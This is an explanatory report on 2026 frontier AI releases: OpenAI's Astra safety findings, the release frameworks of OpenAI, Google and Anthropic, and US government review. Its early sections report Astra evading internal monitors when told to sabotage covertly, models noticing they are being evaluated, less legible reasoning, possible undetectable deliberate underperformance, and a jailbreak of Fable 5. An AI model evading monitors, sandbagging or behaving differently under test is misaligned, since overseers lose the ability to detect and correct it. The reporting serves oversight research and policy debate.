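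Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol, and neither model received a level 4 flag. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would still produce about 630 serious flags. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, although most other kinds of flag were rarer. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of its customers.

Some of the decline in flags could also come from problems that the monitor missed, because it judged the models partly by their reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. This probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because many serious actions, such as deleting data, are visible without the reasoning.

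Anthropic's sandbox figures, which Pogorelec reported in November, come from an environment that the company had deliberately weakened. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Apollo Research had the same problem when it tested Astra for OpenAI. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

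### Reasoning that is becoming harder to read

A monitor that checks only a model's actions can detect a deleted database, but it has much more trouble detecting deliberately poor work, which may look like an honest mistake. The chain of thought can show whether the poor work was deliberate, if the model writes down what it is doing.

OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought lacks the evidence a monitor needs more often than its predecessor's did. Astra can also complete harder tasks without writing out any reasoning, and it has more control over what its reasoning looks like. When OpenAI instructed it to carry out sabotage unnoticed, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. In one of these tests, a specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly all the sabotage. OpenAI did not find Astra hiding complex reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that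 tasks requiring a lot of written reasoning remain easier to monitor.

In most of these tests, OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so the results show what Astra can do, not how often it would try. The limits are still serious. The publication Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

The UK AI Security Institute described the same trend in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of cases in its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in normal use, and evaluators will have more difficulty detecting this if the model's reasoning also becomes less informative.

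OpenAI does not know why Astra's control over its reasoning has increased. It is fairly confident that it did not cause the change by grading the chain of thought directly, which could teach a model to write whatever earns a good grade. Anthropic tries to avoid such grading for the same reason, but discovered this spring that it had done it by accident in a fraction of its training runs. It then froze changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system.

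OpenAI released Astra despite the decline because the model respected restrictions better than Sol in the company's tests. This argument is reasonable if the tests are reliable, but some of them depend on the same reasoning that has become harder to read. The company is studying alternatives, including monitors that examine a model's internal calculations. It has also promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit, which the system card does not specify, unless it finds new ways to show that a model behaves well in unfamiliar situations.

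## How a developer decides when to release

OpenAI followed a written procedure when it decided to release Astra. Google and Anthropic have their own procedures, with steps in a similar order. The developer tests a new model and compares the results with a capability threshold. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, and someone inside the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer then usually opens access in stages. The companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them.

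### OpenAI's thresholds and who applies them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model it needs them during development too, since such a model could do serious damage without ever going on sale, for example if an employee misused it or it acted on its own. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

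- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many important, well-protected systems and write working attacks that use them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can plan a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Staff begin with automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker may get past the refusals. For some tests, they choose in advance a score that suggests the model has reached a threshold. On one set of virology questions, OpenAI set this score at 31%, roughly the level of an expert who outperforms 80% of other experts. Astra scored about 56%. It passed the chosen score on three of four such tests, so OpenAI treated it as High in biology. It fell short on all four tests for Critical.

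OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence, not just scores, and can ask for a deeper investigation before recommending whether to release a model. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and may do so without the group's involvement. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

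The group can therefore advise against a release but cannot block one. The person who decides is also responsible for the company's commercial success, so the board is the main internal check.

### Google's and Anthropic's versions

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, has one critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it helps attackers enough to cause severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI, so Google has to estimate what attackers would do with the model as well as what the model can do. Despite the similar name, the level is probably closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical, because a model can reach it by helping human attackers.

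When a model reaches this level, Google's staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An "appropriate governance function", which Google does not name, must accept it before external release. Google does not require these misuse protections for internal use or further development. It may also give a few trusted testers early access without a full capability assessment, if the release is low-risk and the same body accepts the risk.

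Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns the automation of research. None is specific to cyberattacks, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that the policy had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview.

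Anthropic relies less on fixed test scores than on published Risk Reports, in which it explains whether it thinks a model's benefits justify the risks. Since 29 April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). These powers affect the evidence behind a release but don't give the trust a vote on the release itself.

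| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) | 3.4 (July 2026) |
| Highest cyber threshold | Critical: attacks well-protected systems without human help | Cyber uplift level 1: helps attackers enough to add severe harm | None specific to cyberattacks |
| When protections against misuse must be ready | Before release for High; during development for Critical | Before external release | Varies by threshold |
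| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | An unnamed "governance function" | The company; the trust can request outside review of Risk Reports |
| If a rival has weaker safeguards | May lower its own, under conditions | Considers this when judging the added risk | Does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone |

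### The warning about Astra and the pauses

On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The finding was preliminary and not yet a classification, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* points out. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules. A White House official said the company had told the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

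On 18 August OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many research tasks involving Astra were also on hold because staff had not yet moved them to more secure systems.

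Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns, and that the framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical threshold. OpenAI later explained that it paused after the Hugging Face incident to secure its training systems. Astra was not involved in that incident. The pause is therefore better evidence that OpenAI responds to a serious failure than that it stops training when a model reaches the threshold.

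OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting stricter safety and security requirements for it. The run was for future versions of Astra, so the longer hold probably delayed them more than Astra itself. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September. One of the tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra got a perfect score, but OpenAI cautioned in the system card that the model may have seen some of the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it had memorized.

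OpenAI then built a version with 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also used two previously unknown flaws. This is stronger evidence because the answers could not have been in Astra's training data.

The most relevant tests for the first condition used real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system and gained full control in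 less than 12 hours.

The outside testing company Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and its successful attacks affected browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The first condition refers to "many" hardened systems and flaws of all severity levels. OpenAI reports success in expert tests against one browser and one operating system, so a stricter reading could have justified withholding the Critical rating. OpenAI seems to have judged cautiously, which is to its credit because the rating brings more demanding requirements.

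### Release before the rules were rewritten

OpenAI's framework is stricter for Critical models, requiring the company to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it is unclear whether OpenAI published a new version before Astra's release.

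OpenAI had meanwhile continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. When it rated the model Critical, it also announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release, so the instruction to halt had little practical effect. A developer that chooses when to make the formal rating can finish its safeguards first. This can be sensible, since OpenAI tightened its controls as soon as it suspected a problem, but it means the written rule constrains developers less than it appears to.

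Outsiders also have difficulty checking what "sufficient" means. The 2025 framework gives example safeguards only for the High level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, calls even the High standard "super vague" and says the required level of assurance is unclear. For Astra, OpenAI published a summary of its safeguards report and withheld details that might help attackers. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on the full report, and the leadership approved the launch.

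The company released Astra in stages, starting internally. The model had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and its use was then restricted for a period before it became more widely available as a coding agent. The public release began on 3 September with organisations in Daybreak, and paying users were to follow. For advanced security work, a small group of alpha testers was to get the model first, followed by verified defenders through Daybreak Blue.

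The later stage makes a large difference to defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration attack with ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For the broader set of advanced attack requests, Blue raised the figure to only 3.5%. OpenAI could therefore sell Astra to the public while withholding much of its ability to attack.

### The 63 days from Mythos Preview to Fable 5

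Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but kept it from general release. It made Fable 5 available 63 days later, on 9 June. OpenAI began launching Astra 27 days after its warning. The two periods aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic was already supplying Mythos Preview to partners when it announced the model, while OpenAI was still developing Astra when it gave its warning.

Anthropic's wait depended mainly on building classifiers it trusted enough for general release, not on a threshold. Five days before the Mythos announcement, it had clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it remained free to pause development even when the policy did not require this. It revised the policy twice more before releasing Fable 5, but its summaries of those changes mention biological weapons and outside review, not cyberattacks.

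In both cases the developer released a highly capable model once it was satisfied with the safeguards around it. The timing therefore depended heavily on the developer's assessment of its own safeguards, and a company under commercial pressure may decide too soon that they are adequate.

### What the policies allow when a rival goes first

A developer's safeguards protect the public less if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 60% (these figures are invented). Attackers would probably switch to the rival's model, so OpenAI's stricter safeguards would prevent less harm while still blocking some of its customers' legitimate work.

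OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its requirements in this situation. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In the example, OpenAI could go below 95% but would have to stay above 60%.

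Google considers rivals when it decides whether a release adds an acceptable amount of risk. If a similar public model has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Its rule doesn't require it to announce this conclusion or to remain stricter than the rival.

This reasoning can underestimate the added risk. A second model gives an attacker another chance when the first one refuses, and it may be better at some part of the attack. If every developer reasons this way, one company's weak safeguards can also justify another's, and the second company's decision can then reassure a third. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's slows this process but does not prevent it, because the rival may lower its safeguards again.

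Anthropic used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow those recommendations only in some situations where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

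Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the strongest models. The concern is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models. Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that the situation had not yet arisen.

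In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI accepts part of the argument, concluding that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

### What delay costs and who has accepted it

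OpenAI said the new security rules brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output. It did not publish an estimate of lost sales.

Competition adds to the pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that their different approaches to safety could put their models on different release schedules. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that how long these safety efforts last will depend partly on market pressure. He also thought more of OpenAI's researchers would leave if the company did not pause. A delay can therefore help a developer keep its staff, even if the developer loses customers as a result.

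OpenAI slowed down while a rival, Anthropic, went ahead. Anthropic's Fable 5 was already on general sale when OpenAI warned about Astra. On 14 August, Anthropic said that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. It then released Fable 5.1, early enough for OpenAI to compare the two models when Astra launched. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) reports that Astra won most of OpenAI's own comparisons with Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

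It is hard to judge how much OpenAI lost by that restraint. OpenAI documented the two-week pause and the hold on its largest run, but it had not announced a release date for Astra before the warning, so outsiders cannot tell how late the model was. The delay was also short, and Astra still appeared to be ahead when it came out. OpenAI's framework required it to announce if it lowered its safeguards because of a rival, and it made no such announcement.

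Anthropic's delay is easier to document, because partners were already using Mythos Preview while the public waited. But Anthropic believed that competitors were months from a comparable model, so it had less reason to fear losing customers by waiting. The delay of GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint, because the government had requested that delay.

Other signs of restraint are only intentions. Axios reports that the frontier companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and OpenAI has said it is willing to slow down when its protections are insufficient. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. That leaves each company to decide how much time is enough. Anthropic's 63 days and OpenAI's 27 don't show what a developer would do if it needed many months and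 a rival was already selling a better model.

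## How the US government entered release decisions

The policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic leave each release decision to the company that built the model. In June 2026, the US government began to influence these decisions. President Donald Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary review of the strongest models. Before the review existed, his administration ordered Anthropic to restrict two models and asked OpenAI to delay a third.

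### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June. It deals mainly with cybersecurity and introduces the term "covered frontier model". Under the full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a model is covered if its cyber capabilities reach a threshold that the government sets using classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting other officials. A model would not be covered merely because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

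The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. A developer that followed this procedure with a model like Mythos Preview would give access first to the government, then to early-access partners such as Apple and Microsoft, and later to the public.

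Officials had argued for weeks about how strict the programme should be. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury. If several companies scan the same software with strong models, its maintainers may receive many reports of one flaw. The clearinghouse coordinates the scanning, confirms that flaws are real and helps decide which ones to fix first. Industry takes part voluntarily. Another provision requires officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

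The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or pre-approval for new models. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. But the disclaimer limits only that section, so it does not stop officials from using other powers, such as export controls.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

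The Commerce Department used those controls ten days later. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released, it told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. It had learned that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic complained that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

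US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export". This fits a hosted model poorly, because the customer receives answers generated on request, not the weights. Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce bureau that runs export controls does not count potential access of this kind as a release. The government could instead have put the model itself on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. Anthropic disputed the order but complied.

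Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

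Anthropic published four commitments the same day:

- It will give government partners earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping the testers.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports before publication and take part in the clearinghouse.
- It will create teams for joint research and set aside computing power for government tests.
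- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic didn't say the government had demanded any of these in return for lifting the controls. Some of them continued work the company had been doing with officials for almost two years. It is therefore hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up, beyond losing about three weeks of Fable 5 sales and adopting a classifier that blocks harmless coding requests more often.

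### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before the news broke and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

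OpenAI agreed, and the preview began on 26 June. To choose the customers, OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", and the company said publicly that it should not become the "long-term default". OpenAI accepted the delay because it saw this as the quickest way to a broad release while officials were still designing the framework.

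On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a "green light", and the company released GPT-5.6 to everyone the next day. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, and he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. He didn't list the changes there, so it is hard to judge whether the delay made the model safer. Altman also has a reason to praise the officials, because he will need their cooperation for his next model.

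| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Issued a binding export control order | Made a request |
| When | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Who went without | All existing customers | Everyone outside the preview |
| How long it lasted | 18 days until the controls ended | 13 days from preview to general release |
| Change to the product | New classifier, with more false alarms | "Many changes", not listed |
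| Other concessions | Earlier access for government testers, faster reports, staff and computing power | Names of preview customers, a delayed launch |

The government treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, possibly because of timing. Fable 5 was already on sale when officials learned of the jailbreak, so they could no longer quietly ask Anthropic to postpone the launch. They could still have asked it to withdraw the model voluntarily, and Anthropic has not said whether they did.

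OpenAI had also been talking to the administration about its release since before Anthropic's suspension. This doesn't clearly set it apart from Anthropic, which says it had worked closely with officials for ten weeks.

Another explanation is hostility towards Anthropic. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether the administration had acted for safety or to crush a company it dislikes. The later request to OpenAI suggests that the concern about strong cyber models was real, since OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the government. But that concern doesn't explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request. OpenAI also knew what had just happened to Anthropic, which must have made the request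 harder to refuse.

### Gold Eagle and the choice of partners

In July the administration launched the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle. Its announcement, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), describes a system for receiving reports of flaws, ranking them and getting them fixed, and says the system had already begun work. The announcement does not mention approving access to models.

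CNBC's sources gave a different account that week, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of partners and that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these decisions. Quartz (2026) described the plan as a central government body that would have to approve partners before companies brought them into a launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that companies take part voluntarily and that Washington does not "provide approvals for AI releases". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* accepts the sources' account and argues that the government now has de facto control over distribution.

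As the official said, no published rule requires approval. The executive order lets the government help choose trusted partners, but only alongside developers that have volunteered. However, in the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI sent the government its customers' names and waited for a "green light", which doesn't fit the official's description.

The US government's later role at Anthropic is smaller than CNBC's sources predicted. The company involves the government in reviews for its top tier, Specialized Access, but describes no such step for Defense Access. The government seems to have gained a regular say over the most sensitive users, but not over every partner. OpenAI may have a different arrangement.

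### The framework that the public cannot read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Forlini (2026) reported that only the companies that might take part would learn the details.

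The order requires the cyber tests and the threshold to be kept secret, but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, a White House official replied that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

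Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the government's 30 days with a model, the developer must keep it in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit employees' access. Officials from several agencies carry out the review and have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

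The limit on employees could slow developers' work, because they use their own newest models for coding and research. It could also reduce a real risk. The models that broke into Hugging Face included one that OpenAI never intended to release, and a review limited to products for sale would not cover such a model. But if companies submit only nearly finished models, the review comes too late to prevent accidents during development.

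Open-weight models fall outside the framework, and its text reportedly says that nothing in it restricts them after release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The US government could not easily make those companies submit to review, but it could test their models once they were public.

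Smaller developers fear that keeping the review framework secret will help the largest companies. A developer that has read the rules can prepare secure facilities, choose a launch date that allows for the review and submit the right version of a model, while others may learn late in development that their model is covered. Customers may also come to prefer models that seem to have government approval, which an open-weight developer has no clear way to get. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that groups on both the left and the right want the framework published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, objected on public safety grounds: "If only tech companies know what’s in the rulebook, it doesn’t work."

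The exclusion may also help some of these companies, since a developer that releases open-weight models while catching up avoids a 30-day wait. Many companies with less advanced models will probably never come under the framework. Harm to competition is therefore plausible but not yet demonstrated, and it would fall mainly on a new company whose closed model is approaching the frontier.

The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold, and an adversary could learn which attacks worry the NSA. These reasons don't apply to the review procedure, so the government could keep the tests secret and still publish who reviews a model, how long reviewers have and how a company can object.

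### How allied governments get access

The position of allied governments is also unclear. Axios' sources could not say whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner, and Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the executive order and the export controls as signs that access to frontier AI is becoming a national security matter, decided outside open politics.

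Britain gets access to models by dealing directly with developers. Its AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and later had access to a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Companies and public bodies in other allied countries can join some of the developers' partner programmes.

These routes still depend on American consent. The June order barred foreign nationals everywhere, and the government at first allowed Mythos 5 back only for US organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still talking to officials about restoring access for its international partners. An ally that relied on such a model to protect its power grid could lose it overnight because of a problem it had no part in.

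A published framework could reduce this uncertainty by naming the governments that qualify and explaining when the United States might suspend them. Until then, allies with an established testing body, such as Britain, are in a better position than those that would have to start negotiating during an emergency.

### The case for a government check, and the objections

The administration's main argument is about what the models can do. A source told Axios that the administration stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it wanted to be sure the company had adequate safeguards. Attackers can start using such a model the day it goes on general sale, while a government agency may need weeks to repair its systems. The government also knows things about foreign hackers and its own weaknesses that a developer does not. Without a review, the developer alone decides whether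 its safeguards are good enough, even though it makes money by releasing the model.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical paper from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, objects that the restrictions could end the United States' lead over China. He warned in June that the administration was abandoning its own pro-innovation strategy. In July, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." Axios reported in June that two evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones in cybersecurity. If that is right, delaying an American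 model does little to keep those capabilities from a determined attacker.

One benchmark doesn't show that Kimi K3 was as good overall, and delays of 13 and 18 days are too short to decide a technological race. The argument is stronger if every release faces the full 30 days. Anthropic released three versions of Fable from June to November, so waiting a month each time would take up much of the period in which a version is new. The loss would be smaller if some of that month overlapped with the company's own testing, which is possible.

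Uncertainty may harm AI companies more than delay does. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it’s hard to build when there’s a moving target". The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky expected investors to value AI companies less if the government could hold up their best products.

Dean Ball, another former adviser to the Trump administration, objects that since Mythos the country has had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules, transparency or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it "a backdoor licensing regime". Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's policy, which Trump rescinded as too burdensome.

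Informal power is easy to abuse because a company may not be able to prove that officials treated it unfairly. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. In one, a president gives his own party early access to a strong model before an election. In the other, he delays one company's release while allowing a release by a competitor in which his family has invested. The June order offers limited reassurance, since it applied to a company that the administration was already fighting.

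Publishing criteria and allowing appeals would answer most of Ball's complaint, but not Sacks's, because a fair and open review can still be slow. Speeding up a secret review would answer only Sacks's. Ball's complaint is better supported so far, because the delays have been short and the government did not publish a standard the model had to meet in either case.

### Who should be able to block a release

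Several rival proposals would replace this arrangement. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would move oversight to a civilian-led federal system. Trahan argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", rather than in the national security agencies. The bill would require licensed outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices, and would override state laws on frontier AI.

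In June, Anthropic called for "strong regulation" of releases. In October it was circulating its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico obtained and published. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

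Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before suspending a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would not defer to the department or to the outside evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", points out that the draft doesn't direct the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

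Under these rules, the Commerce Department probably could not have restricted Fable 5 in June. Anthropic's tests indicated that much weaker models could find the same flaws, so a judge might well have seen no imminent billion-dollar risk. That would have been the right result if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is correct. But in a worse case under the same rules, the government would struggle to show imminent harm before a release, because no attack would have happened yet, and a serious jailbreak could spread after the release while lawyers prepared their arguments.

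Critics also dislike the draft bill's treatment of evaluators. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Because the bill would also override many state laws, only Congress could tighten the rules.

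Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, on models that escape control and on automated AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He suggested later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

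The Center for American Progress prefers to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. Officials could presumably act first and defend the decision afterwards, whereas Anthropic would require them to win in court first. The think tank's approach is better suited to an emergency, but a company could be subject to a bad order until the review ends, so the court would need a short deadline.

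A third approach would give the industry more responsibility. In July the administration considered an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises US brokers (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body of this type (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By the end of the month, the body's name was reported to be the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

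Such a body could hire people who understand the models and could revise its standards faster than Congress can pass laws. The president would also have less control over it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits rather than a regulator under White House control. The obvious weakness is that the three companies would help write the rules for their own products and for smaller competitors.

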